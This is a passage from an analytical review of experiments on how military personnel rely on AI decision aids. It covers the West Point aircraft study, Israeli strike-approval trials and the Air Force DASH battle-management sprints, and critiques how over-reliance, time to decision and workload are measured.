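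The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. The paper describes the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals probably include every easier round with AI advice, even when the advice matched that answer. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44 percent of all rounds, which suggests about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The total in the table is 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, and the total in the table is 1,592.

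The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

If the rejection totals include rounds in which participants already agreed with the AI, a rough calculation suggests that the cadets accepted about half of the corrections they needed and the civilians about a fifth. Four of the eight kinds of advice were accurate, so the AI was presumably right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, when they scored 77 percent, they were already right in about 199 of those rounds and needed correcting in 59. Subtracting the 229 "rejections" from 258 leaves 29 rounds in which they switched to the AI's answer. For the civilians, who scored 52 percent during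 practice, the same method gives 78 switches out of about 382 needed corrections. The civilians' acceptance rate would be lower than the cadets' even if their first answers were as accurate as the cadets' were. Kahn and colleagues treat the similar rejection rates as evidence against their hypothesis that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, but if the totals do include agreement, the same counts support it.

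On these assumptions, when the AI contradicted them, the cadets abandoned about 10 percent of their right answers and kept about half of their wrong ones. Sticking mostly with their own answers was a good policy here, though it looks like under-reliance. Advice that is right half the time on a two-option question carries no information, so a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time does better by ignoring it. The cadets couldn't have known this, since the experimenters described the adviser's testing in words and gave no accuracy figure.

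Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which would be a sensible use of that information. However, the paper's tables give overall switching rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent, so this finding needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Whether training made the difference

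The civilians' practice score is a reason to doubt the comparison. Guessing would give 50 percent, so as a group they had barely learned to tell the aircraft apart, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking someone else's answer. The model adjusts for practice accuracy, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not remove the whole effect. Some of the apparent resistance to automation bias could be skill at identifying aircraft.

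The surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and many people began using AI chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. That is a reasonable point about the task, but the surveys were meant to show how people treat advice from an AI, and familiarity with AI could make them more or less willing to follow it. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians, and more of them had studied science or engineering. They all attended one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the statistical model adjusts for sex but not for country.

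The study can't establish that training caused the difference between cadets and civilians, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody tested the cadets before their training or compared them with untrained cadets. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as evidence that training works. One result counts against AI education as the explanation. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as civilians on AI knowledge, but a participant's overall AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice in a model that controlled for the other differences. General military training or the way West Point selects its students might still explain the gap. Giving the AI course to a random half of a class before the test would help to separate these explanations.

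Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now." The researchers want to repeat the experiment with noncommissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants received intelligence from either the software or human officers, then decided whether to approve strikes.

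Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from a human officer than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). More detailed information eliminated this gap. The paper's abstract (reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*) describes the preference for officers as strong evidence of algorithm aversion. It also says that explainable-AI features, which show users what a recommendation is based on, promoted more thoughtful evaluation.

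The experiments are well suited to the researchers' question, which the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes as whether decision-makers defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts. That question is about preference, and judging whether participants relied on the software appropriately is a separate task that requires knowing which strikes they should have approved.

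Approval rates alone don't show whether participants rely on advice appropriately. Suppose participants see 100 proposed strikes and approve 80 when an officer recommends them and 65 when software does. If 35 of the strikes would hit the wrong people, and participants reject exactly those 35 when the software recommends them, they rely on the software perfectly and trust officers too much. If all 100 strikes are sound, they have wrongly rejected 35 of the software's recommendations and 20 of the officers'. Approval rates also don't measure how carefully participants checked the strikes. A group that approved 98 percent of officers' strikes and 95 percent of the software's would show algorithm aversion even though it rejected almost nothing.

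Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting and stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The result means that participants did not favor the software over officers, but it can't show that they would have caught the software's mistakes. The effect of extra information can't show this either, because a gap in approval can close if approval of the software's strikes rises or approval of the officers' strikes falls, and neither change is necessarily an improvement.

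A reader of the paper, commenting on Schneier's post, reported that participants who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. If this secondhand account is right, approval partly measures how people feel about the adversary, not only how they judge the source.

Many strike decisions have no agreed right answer, because the law requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and competent people weigh them differently. But the facts behind a recommendation can be right or wrong, so experimenters could include a few cases in which the file contradicts the recommendation, for example by showing that the suspect's phone now belongs to a relative. The share of those strikes that participants approve would measure over-reliance, and could be collected alongside their preference between officers and software.

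### Earlier combat-identification experiments

Research on this subject began with the problem of friendly fire. By 2001, engineers had designed two combat-identification systems that let a soldier send a microwave or laser signal at a possible target and receive an answer if the target was a friend. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) tested how people might use such aids. In the study, 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Some students had no aid, and others had one that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time.

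The rate of misuse, the researchers' term for over-reliance, was 0.27, and the rate of disuse, or under-reliance, was 0.13. Misuse was more common than disuse regardless of how reliable the aid was.

A higher rate of misuse than disuse doesn't have to mean more mistakes from misuse. If 0.27 is the share of wrong advice that students accepted, and 0.13 the share of right advice that they rejected, an aid that is right 90 percent of the time would lead to 27 mistakes of misuse and 117 of disuse in 1,000 slides. At 60 percent accuracy, assuming the same rates, there would be 108 and 78. Most mistakes with the more reliable aid would therefore come from rejecting right advice, even though students were about twice as likely to err when the aid was wrong. Some of the misuse may also have had nothing to do with the aid, since a student who can't find the camouflaged soldier will probably say that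 nobody is there, whatever the aid reports.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands later gave 24 participants a simulated rifle-mounted aid and measured reliance from response bias, the criterion of signal detection theory. With these aids, an answering signal identifies a friend, but a target that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed. Response bias is a suitable measure because the more soldiers rely on getting no answer, the less other evidence they need before they fire.

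Suppose half of all targets are enemies and the equipment fails for 20 percent of friends. Out of 100 targets, 50 enemies and 10 friends stay silent, so the chance that a silent target is an enemy is five in six. If the equipment fails for half of friends, 25 friends stay silent and the chance drops to two in three. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the ideal criterion for silent targets for a soldier with a sensitivity of 1.5 is about −1.07 in the first case and −0.46 in the second. An evaluator can compare the soldier's actual criterion with these figures. A soldier who stays at −1.07 when the equipment fails half the time relies too much on the silence and will shoot friends as a result.

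Wang and colleagues found that telling participants how reliable the aid was helped them adjust their reliance on it. Their experiment had 24 participants, too few to establish whether such information helps, and experiments that gave similar information about other aids have had mixed results.

### Why the findings conflict

The age of the studies does not fully explain their disagreement. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports strong over-reliance in two simulated drone-strike experiments. The experiments had 135 and 423 participants, according to the Houston Herald. Participants briefly saw eight photographs of targets marked friend or foe, then had to identify individual targets and decide whether to strike, with a second opinion from an AI, according to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI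 for life and death*. The AI's advice was random. Participants knew it could be wrong, yet two-thirds of them let it influence their decisions. According to UC Merced's *Study*, their first choices were right about 70 percent of the time and their final choices about 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

| Study | Decision | Known right answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Is a camouflaged soldier present? | Yes | More misuse than disuse |
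| *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* | Is this target a friend or an enemy? | Yes | Random advice cut accuracy sharply |
| Kahn and colleagues | Is this aircraft friendly or hostile? | Yes | More right advice "rejected" than wrong advice followed |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Should this strike go ahead? | No | Officers preferred to software |

Differences in metrics probably explain the largest part of the conflict between the findings. Only the two 2026 studies report under-reliance, and their evidence for it is indirect. The West Point figure probably includes many people who agreed with the AI from the start, and the Israeli result compares two sources without scoring either. The over-reliance findings are firmer, especially Holbrook's, because people who abandon a right answer on random advice have clearly been misled. Under-reliance may still occur. By a rough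 calculation, the cadets refused half of the corrections they needed, but this estimate rests on about 59 cases and an assumed accuracy.

Reliance also depends on the task. Holbrook's participants had to remember which photographs they had seen, and Dzindolet's had to find people who were hard to see, so neither group could easily check the advice. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, and the main analysis left out the harder rounds, in which a key feature was hidden. Kahn and colleagues had a good reason to exclude those rounds, since a participant who can't verify the advice isn't necessarily wrong to follow it. But their main figures therefore come from the conditions in which people least need an AI. Confidence seems to be part of the explanation. In Holbrook's experiments, people whose first answer was wrong were less confident and more willing to reverse it. *The Social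 Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) summarizes a wider literature in which algorithm aversion also depends strongly on the task, and in which people without expertise in a subject can give algorithmic advice a lot of weight.

The Israeli result is commonly attributed to higher stakes. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when a lot is at risk, as it plainly is in decisions about strikes. Holbrook's experiments are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this argument. The researchers showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real. Interviews and survey answers suggested that participants did so, but they still deferred to the AI.

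Whether the advice favors a strike or restraint may matter more than the stakes. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse their decision when they had identified a civilian ally than when they had identified an enemy, so they resisted advice that would lead to harm more than advice to hold back. The stronger preference for human officers when a strike threatened more collateral damage fits this pattern. A direct test would have the software sometimes recommend calling off a strike that an officer supports. If people readily accept that advice, they object to killing on a machine's recommendation rather than to machines in general.

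Stated reliability explains less of the conflict between the findings. Dzindolet's students over-relied on an aid that was right 60 percent of the time as well as on one that was right 90 percent of the time, and a warning that the AI was fallible did not stop Holbrook's participants from over-relying on it. A general warning doesn't tell people how much weight the advice deserves, whereas Wang and colleagues gave their participants a reliability figure. The order of events cannot be the cause either, because both Holbrook's participants and the cadets answered before they saw the advice.

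### What short scenarios leave out

The median cadet spent 12 minutes on the survey and judged ten aircraft, while an analyst reviewing a live feed may judge hundreds of objects in a shift, tired and with other work waiting. A participant using the software for the first time, in a study about AI, has had no chance to become complacent. The effect of repetition depends partly on how often the software fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Participants in the West Point experiment could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so it also couldn't detect errors of omission, such as missing an aircraft because the software never flagged it.

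Participants in these studies did not have a commander waiting for targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that organizations could instruct personnel, through standing procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from the organization, and a test of individual judgment would miss them. The researchers suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams.

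The lack of real consequences could change behavior in either direction. A person who might kill civilians, or face an inquiry for doing so, may check more carefully than a volunteer earning course credit, but may also fear blame for letting a real enemy escape. Participants may behave better than usual because they know researchers are watching. Another comment on Schneier's post raised this possibility, contrasting the Israeli result with reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds.

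Two-option questions also remove choices that real crews have. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, criticizes earlier experiments for using brief interactions and dilemmas with no intermediate options. An officer who doubts a recommendation can often wait for another sensor pass, ask the analyst a question or choose a smaller weapon. If an experiment recorded these responses as refusals to strike, they would look like algorithm aversion, even though they may be the best use of the advice.

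Scenario studies also hold the number of recommendations fixed, but in practice software changes it. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If commanders approved 90 percent of the human-led targets and only 60 percent of the AI's, they would show marked algorithm aversion but still approve 10,950 AI-generated strikes a year, compared with 90 from the human-led process.

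## Time to decision: definitions and results from Air Force trials

When an AI system generates 50 targets a day, people have to check them, and claims about the system's speed often leave out the time this takes. Time to decision ends when a person commits to acting or not acting. It covers a single decision, unlike mission duration, which some simulations use as a score. Computer logs record events to the millisecond, but the result depends heavily on which two events the evaluator picks and how the evaluator treats cases that nobody decides.

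### Where the clock starts and stops

In a hypothetical case, an aircraft turns toward a base. The AI flags it after 20 seconds, and a recommendation to fire appears on the operator's screen at 30 seconds. The operator opens the recommendation at 50 seconds, checks the radar track and the flight plan, and approves it at 95 seconds. The commander authorizes the shot at 135 seconds.

| Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Interval |
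|---|---|---|
| The AI flags the aircraft | The recommendation appears | 10 seconds |
| The operator opens the recommendation | The operator approves it | 45 seconds |
| The recommendation appears | The operator approves it | 65 seconds |
| The aircraft turns | The operator approves the recommendation | 95 seconds |
| The aircraft turns | The commander authorizes the shot | 135 seconds |

The 10-second interval isn't a time to decision, because it ends before any person has committed to anything. The 45- and 65-second intervals are useful for studying the operator, but they can't be measured for a crew without the aid, because that crew never receives a recommendation. To compare crews with and without the aid, the evaluator has to start timing both at an event in the world, such as the aircraft's turn.

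The choice matters more as software takes over more of the work. Colonel John Ohlund directs the Air Force team behind several trials of AI planning tools. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he explains that a human in the loop helps create the options, while a human on the loop lets the computer recommend, prioritize and sequence them and then makes the final decisions. Moving a person from the first role to the second shortens their part of the job. If the clock starts when the recommendation appears, decisions will look faster even if the whole job takes as long as before.

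A decision to hold fire may not appear in the log. If evaluators time only approvals, a crew that quickly and correctly dismisses false alarms gets no credit, so the interface needs a way to record "no action." Evaluators also need a rule for reversals. A crew that approves a strike after five seconds, looks at the radar and cancels 30 seconds later has taken 35 seconds to decide. Stopping the clock at the first click would make crews that check afterward seem faster than crews that check beforehand.

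### Averages, deadlines and missing decisions

Here are the times of two invented teams that each decide on ten targets.

| | Steady team | Uneven team |
|---|---|---|
| Times, in seconds | 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60 | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 28, 120, 160, 200 |
| Mean | 50 | 60 |
| Median | 50 | 20 |
| Decided within 60 seconds | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Decided within 30 seconds | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

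The steady team is faster by the mean and the uneven team by the median, which is unaffected by how long the three slowest decisions took. The steady team does better when targets stay in view for a minute, but misses all of them when they stay for only 30 seconds. The mission determines the usable window, so the evaluator should set it before the trial rather than after seeing the times. A crew with an AI aid could easily produce the uneven pattern by agreeing quickly with most labels and spending minutes on the few it disputes.

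Suppose the uneven team never decided on its last three targets. If the evaluator drops them, the team's mean falls to 17 seconds, so failing to decide improves its score. If the evaluator enters each of them as 60 seconds, the mean is 30, which is still lower than the steady team's. A reader can't tell from either mean that the team left three targets undecided. The evaluator can instead use the method medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, and plot the share of all cases decided by each second, keeping the undecided ones in the total.

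### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People can usually decide sooner by looking at less evidence, but then they make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. A shorter time to decision therefore doesn't by itself show that an aid has helped, since a crew can also decide faster by being careless. Evaluators can distinguish the aid's benefit from carelessness by setting several deadlines and measuring accuracy at each. The figures below are invented.

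| Deadline | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 60% | 75% |
| 10 seconds | 75% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 88% | 88% |
| 40 seconds | 95% | 90% |

If the evaluator had let both crews choose their own pace, the unaided crew might have taken 40 seconds and scored 95 percent, and the aided crew 10 seconds and 85 percent. Those two results alone could mean only that the aided crew hurried more. The whole table shows that the aid raises scores when crews have 10 seconds to decide and lowers them when they have 40, perhaps because a crew that already has a label makes less use of the extra time. A commander might want this aid for incoming missiles but not for a building, when the crew has more time to decide.

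It also helps to report decision times separately for right and wrong advice. A crew that takes longer over wrong recommendations has probably noticed a problem, even if it accepts some of them. If the times are the same, the crew may not be examining the advice at all.

### DASH 1 and the Maven trial at Nellis

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, companies and a military coding team built AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and tested the tools in simulated combat. Most of the public record consists of interviews with the officers in charge and articles by Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer.

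*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 1, held in April, in which US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with new software. The software worked out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for a given object, from striking it to rescuing it. In the Air Force's initial analysis, people using the software took, on average, a seventh as long to make decisions as before. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error."

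DASH 1 is the only one of the three trials with a published decision time for the whole team. Measuring a baseline was good practice, but the crews always worked without the software first, so they may have been faster with it partly because of experience from the first run. A control crew that did the second set of scenarios without the software would have shown how much that experience helped. Henley gives the ratio but not the times, the number of crews or the events used to start and stop timing.

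The error comparison is also between the software's answers and people's, so it doesn't measure how often the team was wrong. At the same error rate, more answers mean more errors. If the crews had produced 90 valid solutions and 10 invalid ones, software with three times the valid solutions and the same error rate would produce 270 valid solutions and 30 invalid ones that somebody would have to find.

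The trial of the Maven Smart System at Nellis Air Force Base took place in June, between the first two sprints. An AI application recommended actions to teams handling targets that appeared mid-operation, and observers compared its suggestions with the courses of action that operators devised without relying on it. In Henley (2025), *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*, the lead planner, Captain Abby Brown, explains that the trial focused more on the accuracy of recommendations than on their quantity. The article contains no times or error rates. The side-by-side design suits accuracy measurement because it records what people would have decided alone, which evaluators need for measures such as RAIR and RSR. However, it can't produce a decision time for the human-AI team, since the operators weren't using the advice.

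A follow-up exercise with Maven tools repeated the same scenario and targets every day for five days while the environment grew more complex. Henley reports in *Capstone 2025* that operators noticed discrepancies in one tool's targeting recommendations and changed what it prioritized, after which its recommendations became more accurate. Repeating the scenario makes the days easier to compare, but operators remember the previous day's targets, and the adjusted tool was used on the same targets that had prompted the adjustments. An unfamiliar scenario on the last day would have better tested whether the improvement carried over. The exercise generated more than 300 solutions, again with no published decision times.

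### DASH 2 and the cost of review

DASH 2, held in the summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Seven teams of developers watched battle managers work unaided, then had two weeks to build software to help them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The software's accuracy was on par with human performance. In one case, a single change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, but this is a projection.

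Major General Robert Claude gave reporters a more cautious account at a conference that September. People had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold difference in speed per plan. But Claude added that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable." The errors were subtle. As an example, Claude described software that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

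The two accounts aren't easy to reconcile. Ten plans is about three times as many as three, not 30 times as many, so the officials were probably counting different things. Claude's remarks are consistent with accuracy on par with people's only if the people also produced a fair number of unworkable plans.

All these speeds are for generating options, which corresponds to the 10-second interval in the aircraft example. One person reviewing 6,000 options at ten seconds each would need 16 hours and 40 minutes, for problems that the software finished in an hour. Ten seconds also gives the reviewer very little time to notice a flaw, such as a seeker that won't work through cloud.

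Claude's smaller numbers favor the software more, but the time spent checking plans still matters. The AI finished its ten plans 15 minutes and 52 seconds before the people finished their three. One person checking all ten would use up that lead by spending more than about 95 seconds on each.

If the software ranks its options, the crew can take the first one that passes inspection instead of checking them all. How well this works depends on the inspection. Suppose 30 percent of the plans have a flaw, flaws are no rarer near the top of the list, and the reviewer never rejects a sound plan. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the flawed plans will end up choosing a flawed one about 8 percent of the time. A hurried reviewer who catches only 40 percent will do so about 20 percent of the time. The speed-accuracy trade-off has moved from writing plans to reviewing them, so an evaluator who times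 only the writing will miss it.

The question of how much human review the time includes also applies to claims of faster targeting by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and in the Iran war.

### DASH 3: the best machine and the typical human

The task in DASH 3, under way in September 2025, was to generate whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, refueling, routes and timing. Seven development teams worked with US, Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports the main results.

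| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Henley also quotes Ohlund as saying the machines were "up to 90% faster." This doesn't quite fit the table, where the time falls from 19 minutes to under one minute, a cut of about 95 percent. Readers can't tell which figure to use without the underlying times.

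The larger problem is that the comparison sets the best of several tools against people in general. Some tool will always come first, partly through luck. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and each plan had an 80 percent chance of being viable, the top tool would typically score about 90 percent. A fair comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew, and would ideally test the winning tool on new problems.

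Ohlund described the other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately took operators outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems that spanned several domains, such as air, sea and cyberspace. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines both received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the people forgot or misremembered some of what they had read. Before timing began, the company behind the 97 percent score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the narrative documents into a form its software could use.

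The result still has value, because real crises are also unfamiliar and software that keeps 20 pages of weapons data available under pressure would help. But many of the people behind the 48 percent score had never learned the job they were doing, so it probably understates what an experienced joint planning staff would achieve.

The 97 percent may also overstate performance because the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 ignored the weather, and a high score in a trial with little weather is weak evidence that developers had fixed that kind of fault.

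The Air Force also has not published a time to decision for DASH 3 that includes the operators' work on the AI's output. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The time to decision for Nguyen's crew would be the generation time plus the time needed to find and fix the other 20 percent. Generating a course of action is also only one of 13 steps in the framework that the Air Force team uses to produce an executable plan. If all 13 steps took three hours, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one would save 10 percent of the total.

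A trial in May 2026 came closer to timing a whole task. It linked the functions from the three sprints into a single workflow, in which software identified possible actions, matched weapons to them and built courses of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, recalled that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, but that with the tool they could do five or six in that time, or one every eight to 12 minutes. This five- to sixfold gain is much smaller than 400-fold, but more believable because it seems to include the human work. However, it is based on one officer's recollection after a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), that the data were still being analyzed but that there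 were early signs of much faster decisions.

### The missing workload figures

The Air Force has collected data that could answer some of these questions. According to the Department of War, researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2. A photograph in Henley's Air Combat Command article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest DASH* (2026), shows specialists analyzing workload data at another sprint in July 2026. Henley also reports that Elizabeth Frost, who led that sprint for the Air Force Research Laboratory, concluded that good teaming between people and software leaves operators with more spare mental capacity.

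No workload scores from any of the sprints appear to be public as of early December 2026. The workload scale isn't named either, so outsiders can't tell whether Frost's conclusion is based on questionnaires, body sensors or a secondary task. Workload scores would be particularly useful alongside review times. A crew that checks ten plans in the time it used to spend writing three may be working harder than before or barely reading the plans, and readers can't tell which from decision time alone.

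### When the advice arrives

The Air Force trials measured the software's speed but didn't test whether that speed affected people's judgment. A British laboratory study funded by the Ministry of Defence's research arm, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), tried to test this. Seventeen people watched a dim landscape in virtual reality, as if from a drone, and classified objects on the ground as targets or non-targets. A marker over each object turned red or blue to show the AI's classification. In some blocks the color appeared at once and was right 78 percent of the time, while in others it appeared after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent of the time.

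| Share of correct answers | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Overall, calculated from the rows above | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| The AI alone | 78% | 90% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice causes "blind compliance," whereas a delay lets people form their own impression first. The idea is plausible, but "blind" is too strong, because people who always followed wrong advice on a two-option question would score close to zero, and these participants scored 50 percent.

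Speed and reliability also changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of timing. The difference in reliability is unlikely to explain the result, though, because it should, if anything, have made people warier of the instant advice. A simpler explanation is that some participants in the delayed condition had already answered when the color appeared, so they would seem to have resisted wrong advice that they hadn't seen. The paper gives no average response times, so readers can't check this. It also describes the blocks inconsistently, in one place as all having a high workload and in another as alternating between low and high.

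The researchers then simulated teams by combining the answers of people who had worked separately. When instant advice was wrong, teams of eight were right only 74 percent of the time, because members tended to make the same mistake. When delayed advice was wrong, the teams were always right. The 11.7 million simulated decisions that the paper cites as grounds for confidence all come from the same 17 people. Delayed advice that is right 90 percent of the time is wrong in only about 15 of 150 trials, so the perfect score is based on roughly 15 objects.

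Participants had 2.5 seconds to respond, and a late answer counted as a miss. If that deadline also applied in the delayed condition, people had as little as 0.9 seconds left after the advice appeared, and anyone who stopped to weigh it against their own impression risked answering too late. A follow-up could test fast and slow versions of both the 78 and the 90 percent aid, and record late answers separately from wrong ones. It would also need to log whether each answer came before or after the advice.

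## Simulated missions that record several measures at once

Evaluators can't tell from decision time alone whether a faster crew has become more capable or has stopped checking the AI's output. In a simulator, they can record workload, situation awareness, reliance and results during the same missions and see whether these measures change together. In most experiments so far, some measures changed and others didn't.

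### Ten combat missions with 28 soldiers

*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) used data from an Army Research Laboratory project to test a decision-support system on 28 US soldiers. The soldiers formed two teams of 14, and each team fought ten simulated missions over five days. Each team had two squads, each with one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones. A squad had three drivers, three gunners and a commander, who directed it by calling preset "plays", such as a change of formation.

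In half of the missions, the system alerted soldiers when it might help to switch tasks or call a play, and a tool let them reassign the work. For example, a soldier driving a robotic vehicle could switch to keeping watch for another vehicle. In every mission, gunners apparently had software that highlighted enemy forces, so the experiment compared two amounts of automation rather than teams with and without AI.

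Everyone completed the NASA-TLX after each mission. Mullins and Fiore left out its performance item, which they considered distinct from workload. They measured performance by the length of the mission, because a delay in any one role held up the whole team.

They combined the two measures into a score called team cognitive efficiency:

efficiency = standardized performance − standardized workload

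A standardized score is how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) a value is above or below the average. Suppose missions last 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes, and workload ratings average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A team that finishes in 35 minutes has a performance score of +1, since shorter is better. Three of its members might score as follows.

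| Invented case | Workload rating | Standardized workload | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40 | −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Gunner | 50 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Commander | 65 | +1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The aid raised efficiency by an estimated 0.54 on a standardized scale, a statistically significant effect that accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in scores. Mullins and Fiore conclude that the gain in performance outweighed the added workload, but they don't report workload and mission length separately, so readers can't tell whether either rose. In the invented case, a gain of 0.54 could come from missions 2.7 minutes shorter, from workload ratings 5.4 points lower, or even from missions five minutes longer if ratings fell by 15.4 points.

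Commanders benefited less than gunners, by 0.47. Mullins and Fiore suggest this was because commanders still had to evaluate the system's suggestions before passing them on. That is plausible, and the difference between roles must come entirely from the workload ratings, since everyone in a mission has the same mission length. But there were only four commanders, and the aid's effect did not differ significantly by role in the final statistical model.

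The teams differed more clearly. With the aid, the second team's average score rose from −0.70 to 0.00, while the first team's rose only from −0.27 to −0.07. In the final model, the aid's remaining effect, which probably represents the first team, was not significant (0.06 in the paper's table and 0.11 in its text). Members of the second team knew one another less well, and Mullins and Fiore infer that the aid made up for this. With only two teams, any other difference between them would explain the result equally well.

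The soldiers also wore microphones, and software transcribed their speech and counted different types of words. With the aid, they used more words that suggest insight and had a more positive tone. They did not use significantly more words about perception, which the researchers had chosen as a possible sign of situation awareness. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the aid left soldiers better informed.

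### Problems with the efficiency score

Mullins and Fiore have good reason to examine workload and performance together. A gunner who uses spare attention to warn other vehicles may report a higher workload, but the warnings may help the team. An evaluator who treated every rise in workload as a fault would reject an aid that led the gunner to do this.

Subtracting one from the other, however, requires deciding how many points of workload equal a minute of mission time. The formula gives equal weight to one standard deviation of each, so in the invented case five minutes of mission time count as much as 10 points of workload. A commander racing to reach a bridge might accept far more than 10 extra points to save five minutes, while one planning for a third night of fighting might not. This equivalence also depends on the scenarios. If mission lengths had a standard deviation of 10 minutes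 instead of five, 10 points of workload would count as much as 10 minutes.

Because the scores are relative to the sample, the average is zero even if every crew is dangerously overloaded. A score of 0.5 in one trial isn't comparable to 0.5 in another, and a passing mark wouldn't mean the same thing in both.

Mission length also doesn't measure how many vehicles the team lost or how many enemies it drove past, so a short mission may be a bad one. The invented accepting team, which approved every label in five seconds and rated its workload at 25, would easily beat the checking team on efficiency, even though approving every label is the behavior that an evaluator of AI aids most needs to detect.

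The experiment also produced less data than it appears to have. The 28 soldiers could supply 280 workload ratings, but the two teams flew ten missions each and so produced only 20 mission lengths. The statistical model accounted for repeated ratings by the same person but not for the 14 people on each team sharing the same result, so it probably overstates how precisely the experiment measured the aid's effect.

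### Harder missions and different AI behaviors

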